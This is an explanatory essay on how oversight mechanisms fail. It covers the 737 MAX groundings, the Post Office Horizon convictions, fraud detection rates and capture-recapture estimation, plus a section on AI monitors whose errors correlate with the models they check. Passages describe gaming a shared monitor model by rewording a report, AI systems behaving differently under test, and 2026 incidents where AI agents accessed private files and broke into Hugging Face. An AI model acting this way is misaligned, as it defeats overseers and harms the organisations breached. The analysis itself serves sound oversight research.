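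On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to cut off the motor that moves the tail, and Boeing began to rewrite the flight-control software. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, as many as 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet. The fleet kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

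Before the first crash, the safeguards largely failed together, because foreign regulators, pilots, airlines and reporters had no good way of learning that one broken sensor could make the aircraft dive. By mid-November 2018 they knew, because Boeing and the FAA had described the problem publicly. For the next four months, foreign authorities mostly waited for the FAA, which was waiting for Boeing's new software.

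### Who grounded the aircraft

| March 2019 | Authorities that stopped 737 MAX flights | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | China, then Indonesia | Told other countries the aircraft was airworthy |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain and several other European countries, then the EU's regulator for all its members, then India | Replied that no other authority had given it data to justify a grounding |
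| 13 | Canada, then the United States a few hours later | Grounded the aircraft |

The authorities that first grounded the Boeing 737 MAX had no better evidence than the FAA. China's regulator cited facts already in the news: two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off in similar ways. Canada changed its position only after seeing satellite tracking that showed similarities between the Ethiopian and Lion Air flights. The FAA cited the same data, along with evidence from the crash site, when it grounded the aircraft.

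China differed from the FAA mainly in its interests. It was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing an airliner to compete with the 737, so grounding an American aircraft was politically easier for it. Its motives may not have been purely about safety, but neither Boeing nor the FAA could do much to change them. A body can be independent because its interests differ, even when it has the same information as everyone else.

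China and the other early movers also required evidence that the aircraft was safe, while the FAA required evidence that it was unsafe before grounding it. Grounding the fleet for a week by mistake would have been expensive, but a third crash would have been far worse, so it made sense to act before the evidence was conclusive.

The early groundings also led other regulators to stop routinely accepting American approval. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors. Europe's regulator did its own review and cleared it in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

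### What prosecutors and courts added

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. No outside monitor checked the improvements, so the prosecutors relied heavily on Boeing's account, much as the FAA had. Two days before the agreement was due to expire in January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight.

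Prosecutors then decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the department dropped the charge in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). O'Connor approved the dismissal that November. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but said he had no authority to block it, as Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports.

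The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the appeals court shut them out twice. In 2023 it called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature, and on 31 March 2026 it ruled that the challenge came too late. Cassell represents one side, but O'Connor found in 2022 that prosecutors broke the law by failing to consult the families. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the appeals court refused to rehear the case in May 2026.

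Civil claims over the 737 MAX continue. In August 2026, a UN worker's family was preparing for a third federal jury trial over damages from the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*. In July, investors who say Boeing hid safety problems lost the right to sue as a class, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

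The criminal case and the lawsuits brought the families money and produced some of the evidence about what Boeing's staff had concealed. They could not have prevented the second crash, which came nineteen weeks after the first, and only the groundings were fast enough to prevent a third.

### Convictions that rested on one computer

Most British post offices are small shops whose owners, called subpostmasters, run the counter under contract. From 2000 the government-owned Post Office required them to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu built and ran. Horizon used a branch's transactions to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch had less, the subpostmaster had to make up the difference.

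Suppose a fault recorded one customer's £400 deposit twice. Horizon would show £800 in cash, the subpostmaster would find £400, and the Post Office would treat the missing £400 as a debt. She could call a helpline but could not dispute the figure in Horizon. If she paid from her savings, the Post Office would have no reason to look further. If she could not pay and signed the accounts as balanced so that she could open the next day, she would have committed false accounting.

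In England a private body can bring criminal charges, and the Post Office did so without the police or state prosecutors first reviewing the evidence, although it was also the supposed victim and the investigator. Courts across the United Kingdom wrongly convicted about 1,000 people in the Horizon scandal between 1999 and 2015, according to *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025). The public inquiry found that 59 victims had contemplated suicide, and that there was a real possibility 13 people had killed themselves because of what they suffered.

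The law made the computer's figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts now presume a computer was working unless someone shows that it may not have been, in which case the prosecutor must prove that it was. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office had pressed for the change because prosecutions could fail on technicalities.

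A defendant could in theory overturn the presumption, but the evidence she needed was in Fujitsu's fault logs. According to the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), there was no sign that the Post Office had disclosed those logs in any case before the High Court litigation that began in 2017. When lawyers for Seema Misra, a subpostmaster, asked for Horizon data in 2009, Post Office staff objected to the cost of getting it from Fujitsu. Another official marked an article about Horizon's reliability as sensitive because the defence could use it.

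People disagree about whether the presumption caused the wrongful convictions. Probable Futures, a research project at Northumbria University, argues that prosecutors should have to prove their software reliable because the subpostmasters could not rebut the presumption. The UK government blames deliberate failures to disclose evidence and argues that a new rule would not stop people from misleading a court. The old rule would probably have been a weak barrier, because in *R v Shephard* (1992) the highest court accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills were working. The Post Office could have relied on the word of Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who wrote statements for its prosecutions saying that he fully believed Horizon recorded data accurately. He knew at the time of at least two faults that he did not mention. A stricter rule would help mainly if it forced the prosecutor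 to hand over the fault logs.

### Why everyone accepted the same figures

Each body that might have caught the error took its evidence from the Post Office or from Horizon:

- The Post Office's own auditors visited branches and counted the cash, but they compared it with Horizon's figure. They could confirm a gap without being able to tell whether it was real.
- Ernst & Young, which audited the Post Office's accounts, warned managers in 2011 about weak controls over who at Fujitsu could change the system. But an outside audit is meant to establish whether a company's accounts are broadly right. Subpostmasters who later sued claimed losses of about £18 million over some 17 years, or roughly £1 million a year at a company with a turnover of around £1 billion.
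- Ministers relied on the company they owned. In 2009 two members of Parliament passed on complaints from constituents, and the minister forwarded the letters to the Post Office's managing director.
- Another prosecutor was not necessarily an independent check either. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports.

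Each conviction appeared to reinforce the claim that Horizon was reliable, as the Court of Appeal noted in its summary of the 2021 ruling, *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited*. Rod Ismay, a Post Office manager, had already used the record of prosecutions to support that claim in a 2010 internal report.

This reasoning is circular. A conviction supports Horizon only if the court would have been less likely to convict had Horizon been wrong. If courts convict 90% of defendants who stole money and 90% of those whose shortfall came from a software fault, even nine hundred convictions are no evidence of whether Horizon was right.

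Ismay's report also considered an independent review of Horizon. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any review in court, and that it would have to halt all its prosecutions if it seemed to doubt its own system. The Post Office decided against a review. In 2013 its outside barrister, Simon Clarke, advised that Jenkins's silence had put the Post Office in breach of its duties to defendants. Weeks later Clarke learned that somebody had ordered staff to shred the minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults.

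### How the truth came out

Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009. Its reporters could talk to people in different towns who had never met and who described the same fault, so they did not need the Post Office's evidence. Subpostmasters told one another's stories in the press and formed a campaign group led by Alan Bates. A BBC programme followed in 2011. In 2012 the Post Office hired the investigators Second Sight, who concluded that Horizon could be flawed in some circumstances. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, and its chief lawyer sent Computer Weekly a threatening letter, according to the magazine's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

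Public scrutiny had revealed the danger, but it took the group lawsuit to prove what had happened inside the computer system. The formal group litigation began in 2017 and represented about 580 subpostmasters. Their average loss was around £31,000, far too little to justify any of them suing alone, but together they attracted a commercial funder. They hired their own computer expert, and the court made the Post Office produce Fujitsu's fault records.

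The Post Office spent more than £100 million on the case, over five times the losses claimed. Partway through, it asked the judge, Peter Fraser, to step aside. *Coulson persuaded not to speak out over Post Office slur* (Rose, 2026) recounts that Fraser refused and that Sir Peter Coulson, an appeal judge, denied the Post Office an appeal. In December 2019 Fraser found 25 faults that could have affected branch accounts, 22 of which had left lasting effects. He also found that Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing, and that the change would look as if the subpostmaster had made it.

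The claimants had settled shortly before that judgment for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. The lawsuit compensated them poorly, but it worked because it could force the Post Office to produce documents, which none of the earlier efforts could do.

Other bodies then acted on the lawsuit's findings. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send doubtful convictions back to court, had been receiving applications since March 2015 but moved slowly because it knew the civil case was under way. It referred the cases after Fraser's findings, and in April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of 42 convictions, finding that the other three prosecutions did not depend on Horizon. Parliament overturned about 900 more convictions by statute in May 2024, after a television drama had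 caused a public outcry, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*.

Until about 2009, the mechanisms failed together because most of the outside bodies had only the Post Office's word. After that, more and more of the delay came from bodies waiting for one another, even though the commission had the power to demand documents from public bodies and ministers could have ordered a review of a company they owned. Delays add up when mechanisms wait for one another. Four bodies that each need three years will take three years if they work at the same time, but twelve if they work one after another.

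Police investigating the Post Office are still holding back their recommendations on charges until the public inquiry reports (Post Office Scandal, *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, 2026). The inquiry published its first volume, on the human impact and compensation, in July 2025. In July 2026 its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, wrote that the other five were still some months away, partly because he must give people he criticises a chance to respond (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). That rule is fair to those people, but it also delays the police recommendations.

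In his first volume, Williams concluded that some senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors. By the end of September 2026 the government had paid about £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 people. In October it ordered an investigation of the software that branches used before Horizon, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

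### When the checkers use similar AI models

Everyone who relied on Horizon knew they were using the same system. With AI models, a shared dependency could be harder to see, because a company, its auditor, its regulator and a court might each choose a different model and still end up with the same mistakes.

American federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their latest inventory, including 445 that they classed as high-impact, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). Caputo proposes that courts and Congress use AI to examine agencies' long technical records, which few judges have time to read. This could give overseers a real check on agencies, whose word they now mostly take. How much it helps depends partly on whether the overseer's model detects what the agency's model missed.

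*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. The most similar pair, one model from Google and one from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the test and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those questions. Neither company had publicly described a link between the two models. An auditor who used one to check the other would have missed almost all of the errors they shared.

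More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. The characteristics the researchers recorded, including accuracy, explained between 34% and 62% of the differences in how often pairs of models agreed on errors. A buyer therefore can't rule out shared mistakes just by choosing models from different companies.

Goel and colleagues studied what this does to oversight in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity, since two good models will agree on most questions because both are right. The researchers therefore built on a standard correction for chance:

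similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is the extra agreement divided by the largest possible extra agreement, or 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The researchers' measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

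"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" found that when one model graded others, it gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy. When a weaker model supervised a stronger one's training, the stronger model gained more if the two knew different things. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable. An AI auditor could therefore be most lenient towards the models it most resembles, and the problem may grow as models improve.

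An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found that all 37 models in its study failed the same 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 with ten options each. If each model were wrong half the time and their errors were independent, the chance of all 37 missing a given question would be about one in 137 billion. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others.

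*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a newer measure that accounts for a model answering the same question differently each time. Two models each answer a question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers. If both are right in 10 pairs, exactly one is wrong in 9, and both give the same wrong answer in 6, the score is 6 out of the 15 pairs with any error, or 40%. The paper reports that an estimate of how differently two models produce their answers predicts how often they fail together.

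The danger grows if a company can use the same model as its regulator. Suppose the model spots the problem in a misleading safety report 80% of the time, and the company keeps rewording the report and testing it. If each version has a separate one-in-five chance of getting through, the company has an 89% chance of finding a version that gets through within ten attempts, and it can submit that version. A regulator with an independent model would still catch the problem 80% of the time.

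A shared model's output can also become shared evidence. The British legal presumption that computers work does not exclude AI, and the government's 2025 review proposed that any reform should cover AI-generated evidence. Until the law changes, a defendant facing an AI system's output could be at the same disadvantage as the subpostmasters were.

These results may not fully carry over to institutions. The first three papers mostly tested models that are now old, and much of the evidence comes from exam questions with one correct answer, whereas an auditor has to decide which documents to ask for and whom to believe. Some shared "errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key, which is likely when nearly every model picks the same "wrong" option. Two bodies that use the same model can still make fairly independent checks if they give it different evidence, while two very different models that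 read the same misleading company report will probably both be misled.

Human experts share mistakes too, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, so replacing two human reviewers with two similar models might not make shared mistakes more common. No study has measured how often auditors, regulators and courts miss the same problems when they use AI in their real work.

Models that share errors can also fail together less often than independent models if they are more accurate. Two independent models that are each right 70% of the time are both wrong on 9% of questions, while two identical models that are right 95% of the time are both wrong on only 5%. But pairing one of the 95% models with an independent 70% model lowers this to 1.5%.

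## Measuring what is caught and what every mechanism misses

The General Motors ignition switch, Volkswagen's emissions software and the Post Office's Horizon system became case studies because somebody eventually exposed them. Nobody can write a case study of a danger that every mechanism missed. Case studies can therefore show how one safeguard caught a danger that another had missed, but not how often a missed danger is later caught.

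Suppose one industry has sold 25 dangerous products and another has sold 200, and outsiders have exposed 20 in each. A book about either industry could have 20 chapters and credit the press with ten of the discoveries. But the press caught 40% of the dangerous products in the first industry and 5% in the second. To tell the industries apart, you need an estimate of how many dangerous products nobody found.

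### Who exposed corporate fraud

Corporate fraud is a good place to look for such an estimate because exposed frauds at large American companies nearly always leave a public record. Law firms file shareholder class actions almost automatically when bad news pushes a share price down. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, used these suits to list frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004.

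The researchers started with 2,171 suits and kept the 501 against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed weak cases, such as those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, which left 216. These are alleged frauds, because companies settle such cases before a verdict.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who had set the exposure in motion. For example, they credit the exposure of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, rarely announce themselves, so the researchers credited them whenever bets against a company had risen unusually high in the three months before the fraud came out.

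The company's own managers or directors revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, and other people revealed the remaining 152. The table's last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
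| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The SEC, the federal agency that polices the securities markets, exposed half as many frauds as regulators such as the FDA, which were not looking for securities fraud. Dyck and colleagues think this is because employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their ordinary work, while the SEC has to search for it. Journalists do much better when the cases are weighted by size, probably because a small fraud at an obscure company makes a poor story.

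The figures differ slightly from those in the 2007 working paper of the same title, which people still quote. The working paper attributed 19% of exposures to employees, 16% to industry regulators, 14% each to auditors and the media, and 6% to the SEC. It used 230 cases, and the published article drops 14 of them because the company could not have known at the time that its optimistic statements would prove wrong. A 2007 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) put the combined share of auditors, industry regulators and the SEC at just over 35%, compared with 30% in the published table.

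Money seems to make employees more willing to report fraud. Healthcare companies get much of their income from the government, so their employees can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%), but only 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%). The gap remained after the researchers accounted for healthcare's heavy regulation and the number of management layers in each company. Rewards did not seem to attract baseless claims, since 13 of the 30 original healthcare suits (43%) failed the researchers' filters, compared with 272 of 471 (58%) elsewhere. Seventeen frauds is a small sample, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is plausible because speaking up is risky. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their responsibility.

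These percentages are shares of the frauds that were exposed, so the SEC's 7% doesn't mean it catches 7% of all frauds. Without the SEC, someone else might have found those ten frauds a month later. The study credits each case to a single detector, so it can't show how often two of them were investigating the same fraud.

Changes in the shares are just as hard to interpret. After Congress tightened the rules for auditors in 2002, their share rose from 6% (7 of 114 cases) to 24% (9 of 38). Auditors may have become more alert, but their share would also have risen if they had found the same number of frauds while everybody else found fewer.

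Dyck and colleagues point out that the record also omits frauds that a company stopped before the public heard of them, and frauds that nobody attempted for fear of getting caught. A good board of directors or a feared inspector could therefore prevent a great deal of harm without appearing in the table.

### What the collapse of an auditor revealed

In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies, including Enron. When Enron's accounts turned out to be false, Andersen's reputation collapsed and its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to check the old accounts carefully, and reporters and short sellers were looking for similar fraud at the same companies.

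Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, use this burst of attention to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Suppose 10% of companies are committing fraud, whoever audits them. If investigators uncover all of it at Andersen's former clients, they expose 10% of those companies. If ordinary oversight exposes 3% of the other companies over the same period, it is catching three frauds in ten:

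detection rate = share of other companies exposed / share of former Andersen clients exposed

The calculation assumes that fraud was equally common in both groups before the scandal and that the extra attention uncovered all of it at Andersen's former clients.

The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that began by the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so companies could not have changed their behaviour in advance.

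The researchers measured misconduct in four ways. The detection rate was 29% for frauds that auditors exposed, 34% for restatements caused by more than clerical error, 47% for shareholder suits, and 52% for SEC enforcement cases. They trusted the auditor and restatement figures most, because a new auditor is likely to find false accounts but unlikely to find misconduct such as price-fixing. Those two measures together give a detection rate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

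Based on the reported ratio, about 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) restated their accounts, compared with about 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%). The figure for frauds exposed by auditors is much less reliable because it corresponds to only about seven such frauds at former Andersen clients and 14 elsewhere.

In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a fraud that later led to a substantial shareholder settlement. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that are caught, gives about 10% of companies committing fraud, with a range of 7% to 14%. An estimate of total fraud makes it possible to compare a safeguard's benefits with its costs. The researchers estimate that cutting the share from 10% to 9% would have saved investors about $25 billion a year in 2004, more than the $19.9 billion a year that companies spent on complying with the 2002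 law.

The main reason to doubt the estimate is that Andersen's clients may have been more dishonest than other companies. If they committed fraud twice as often as other companies, ordinary oversight would catch 66% of frauds instead of 33%.

The researchers tested this in several ways. Andersen's clients were not significantly worse than other companies on any of eight measures of fraud or likely fraud from 1998 to 2000. From 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, the two groups again did not differ significantly in exposed misconduct. Leaving out individual industries and regions, including Texas, where Enron was based, also made little difference.

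These checks are fairly reassuring but not conclusive. Four of the eight measures count only detected misconduct, and a lax auditor's clients could have committed more that went undetected. The other four mostly avoid this problem because they use scores that predict manipulation from a company's published figures. A nervous new auditor might also have demanded corrections that other auditors would have let pass, so part of the gap may reflect strictness rather than hidden fraud.

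If the other assumption is wrong, the true detection rate is lower. For example, if the extra attention uncovered only 80% of the fraud at Andersen's former clients, the rate would be about 27%. A third is therefore a reasonable estimate for large American companies around 2001, but it could be too high or too low. It also depends on what counts as fraud. One model that the researchers cite covers a much wider range of accounting manipulation and estimates that only 6% of it is detected.

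### Counting fish, and cases nobody found

Researchers can't wait for an auditor to collapse every time they want to know how much is hidden. Biologists have long used an easier method, capture-recapture, to count animals they can't see. In the 1890s the Danish scientist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used it to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord. You catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later catch more. If 30% of the marked fish turn up in the later catch, that catch probably contains about 30% of all the fish.

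The same reasoning works for dangers that two separate mechanisms have found. Suppose a regulator finds 40 dangerous products, the press finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The press found 12 of the regulator's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all dangerous products, its 30 finds imply a total of 100. In general,

total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both

which here is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The two lists contain 58 different products, since 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so both mechanisms missed about 42.

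Now suppose 24 products are on both lists. The formula gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The lists contain 46 different products, so only about four are missing.

| On both lists | Estimated total | Found by at least one | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 64 | 136 |
| 12 | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| 24 | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| 30 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The estimate depends heavily on the number on both lists, and when that number is small, chance can change it by a large proportion. With 8 on both lists instead of 12, the estimate would have been 150, and with 16 it would have been 75.

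The method can work well on accident records. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, applied it to deaths from work accidents in Norway between 2000 and 2003. The labour inspectorate recorded 171 deaths, the national register of causes of death recorded 141, and 98 were in both. The formula gives an estimated total of 171 × 141 / 98, or 246. The two lists contained 214 different deaths, so the formula predicted that both had missed 32.

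The researchers then searched two compensation registers and found 32 more deaths, exactly matching the estimate. The exact match was partly luck. Pairing the inspectorate with one of the compensation registers gave an estimate of 265, and some deaths may have been in none of the four registers. But the matching estimate was far better than the inspectorate's own count, which included only 70% of the deaths the researchers eventually found. Comparing the lists also showed that the inspectorate tended to miss certain kinds of deaths, including those in road accidents and in health and social services.

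### When the overlap misleads

The formula assumes that the two lists are independent. That was roughly right in Norway, because employers report deaths to the inspectorate while doctors fill in death certificates, but it is often wrong for regulators and reporters.

Suppose that 20 of the 24 shared cases in the second example reached the newspapers only because the regulator issued a press release. The press then found 10 cases on its own, 4 of which are also on the regulator's list, so the estimated total is 40 × 10 / 4 = 100. The estimated number that both missed is 54, not 4. Most of the overlap came from reporters following the regulator, so it was not evidence of excellent coverage.

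Health researchers have run into the same problem. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examines methods for estimating the size of hidden groups, such as problem drug users, from the lists of several services. When one service refers people directly to another, the standard methods can be seriously wrong, even though they include corrections for linked lists. The paper calls the people referred this way "precaptured". Similarly, a story is precaptured when a journalist gets it from a regulator's announcement.

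Two lists can also be linked when nobody passes information on, because some dangers are harder than others for everyone to find, as in Eckhardt and Lee's work on software. The overlap is then too large and the estimated total too small. As an extreme case, suppose another 50 dangerous products exist and the only evidence about them is in the manufacturers' files. The regulator would still have 40 cases and the press 30, with 12 on both lists, so the formula would still give 100, although the true total would be 150.

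Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, addresses this problem in a study of cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. Ormosi looked at how often companies that had been caught once were caught again in European cases from 1985 to 2005, and estimated that the authorities discover less than a fifth of cartels. Companies that have never been caught are probably better at hiding, so Ormosi treats this estimate as an upper limit for cartels as a whole.

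A link between mechanisms can also make the estimate too high. If the regulator checks factories and the press mostly covers toys, they will seldom find the same case. With 3 shared cases instead of 12, the formula gives 400 dangerous products, even though the overlap may be small only because the two have divided up the work. Little overlap can therefore mean that a lot is being missed or that the mechanisms complement each other well, and heavy overlap can mean good coverage or shared attention.

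A third list helps to tell these apart. Suppose lawsuits have exposed 50 dangerous products, of which the regulator had found 20 and the press 15. If the regulator and the press work independently, about 50 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6 of the 50 should appear on both their lists. If 12 do, the lists are linked, and an estimate from those two alone will probably be too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies based on French health records, strongly recommends using at least three sources for this reason, since hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often also responsible for notifying the other registers. Only one of the studies it reviewed had used three databases.

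### From accounts to machines

The fraud studies are the best available evidence on who finds hidden corporate wrongdoing, but some of their findings won't carry over to dangerous technology. Analysts, short sellers, auditors, shareholders, clients and competitors exposed 71 of the 152 frauds, or 47%. Most of them had a financial reason to study a company's accounts, which listed companies have to publish every quarter. A water heater manufacturer doesn't have to publish its test results every quarter, and few investors make a living by reading them. Without people like these looking, a larger share of technological dangers could stay hidden.

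Fraud is also deliberate, so at least one person in the company knows about it. By contrast, GM's engineers knew that their cars stalled but thought of it as an inconvenience rather than a danger. An employee can't report a danger that nobody at the company has recognised, however large the reward. But a company that doesn't know about a danger isn't trying to hide it, so outsiders may find it more easily once they look. A third of frauds are caught, but the share of technological dangers caught could be higher or lower.

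The research method does carry over. A burst of scrutiny of some companies works even better if officials choose the companies at random, which removes the worry about Andersen's clients. For AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, reviewers could pick 20,000 work sessions at random and examine each one thoroughly. If they found serious misbehaviour in 100 of them, or 0.5%, and the usual monitoring had flagged it in only 0.1% of all sessions, that monitoring would be catching at most a fifth. The company would have to give the reviewers its full logs.

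Capture-recapture needs less access but better records. For car accidents or AI incidents, useful data would have these features:

- At least two lists, and preferably three, from people who learn of incidents in different ways, such as companies' reports to a regulator, insurance claims and customers' complaints. A database that its editors fill from news stories can't serve as a check on the press.
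- A way to recognise the same incident on different lists. Norwegian deaths have an identity number, but a developer and its customer may describe the same AI failure very differently. If researchers fail to match 3 of the 12 shared cases in the first example, the estimate rises from 100 to 133.
- A record of everyone who found each incident, when they found it and who told them. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), which discusses the same method for factory inspectors, makes clear that it needs separate counts of the defects each inspector found alone and those both found. A list that credits only the first finder, as the fraud study does, throws this information away.
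- A shared definition of what counts, since two lists with different definitions will overlap too little.

Even with such records, the method can count only events that someone could have identified correctly. NHTSA had the Wisconsin trooper's report on the fatal Cobalt crash, but nobody there had recorded it as an ignition failure, so three lists of ignition failures would all have left it out.

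AI developers also need to know what their own tests have missed, and a related statistical method, the Good-Turing estimate from 1953, can help. If 1,000 test sessions produce 20 kinds of failure that each appear only once, the chance that the next session produces a new kind is about 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Failures that have appeared only once suggest that there are more kinds to find. If every known kind has appeared many times, testing has probably found most of the common ones.

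A developer who keeps checking this figure and stops as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that allows for this by calculating an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. The limit holds with a chosen level of confidence however often the developer checks. On real records of AI coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than simpler methods based on Good-Turing.

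The guarantee depends on the test sessions resembling real use, or differing from it in a known way, and on someone correctly labelling failures in at least some of the sessions. If an AI system behaves differently when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, its test sessions are weak evidence about real use. A low chance of a new failure can still be a high risk. If a system runs ten million sessions a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about ten times a day. The method also treats a deleted database and a spelling mistake alike unless the developer counts only serious failures.

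## Frontier AI in 2026: which mechanisms caught which failures

Two AI incidents from the summer of 2026 are unusually well documented. In June, an OpenAI agent reached private files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI discovered this weeks later. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets, and Hugging Face discovered the break-in. No regulator, court or reporter discovered either one, although California already had a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents.

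### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and responding to critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage these risks. A company breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own plan, so it can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less.

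A developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the report to Cal OES includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

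The public cannot see these reports because SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law. The office and the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027 the office must also write a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to leave out most of the useful details to keep them anonymous.

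Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents are legally protected if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. They can sue an employer that retaliates. The protection doesn't cover employees who go to the press, or those in other jobs, such as sales, who hear about an incident.

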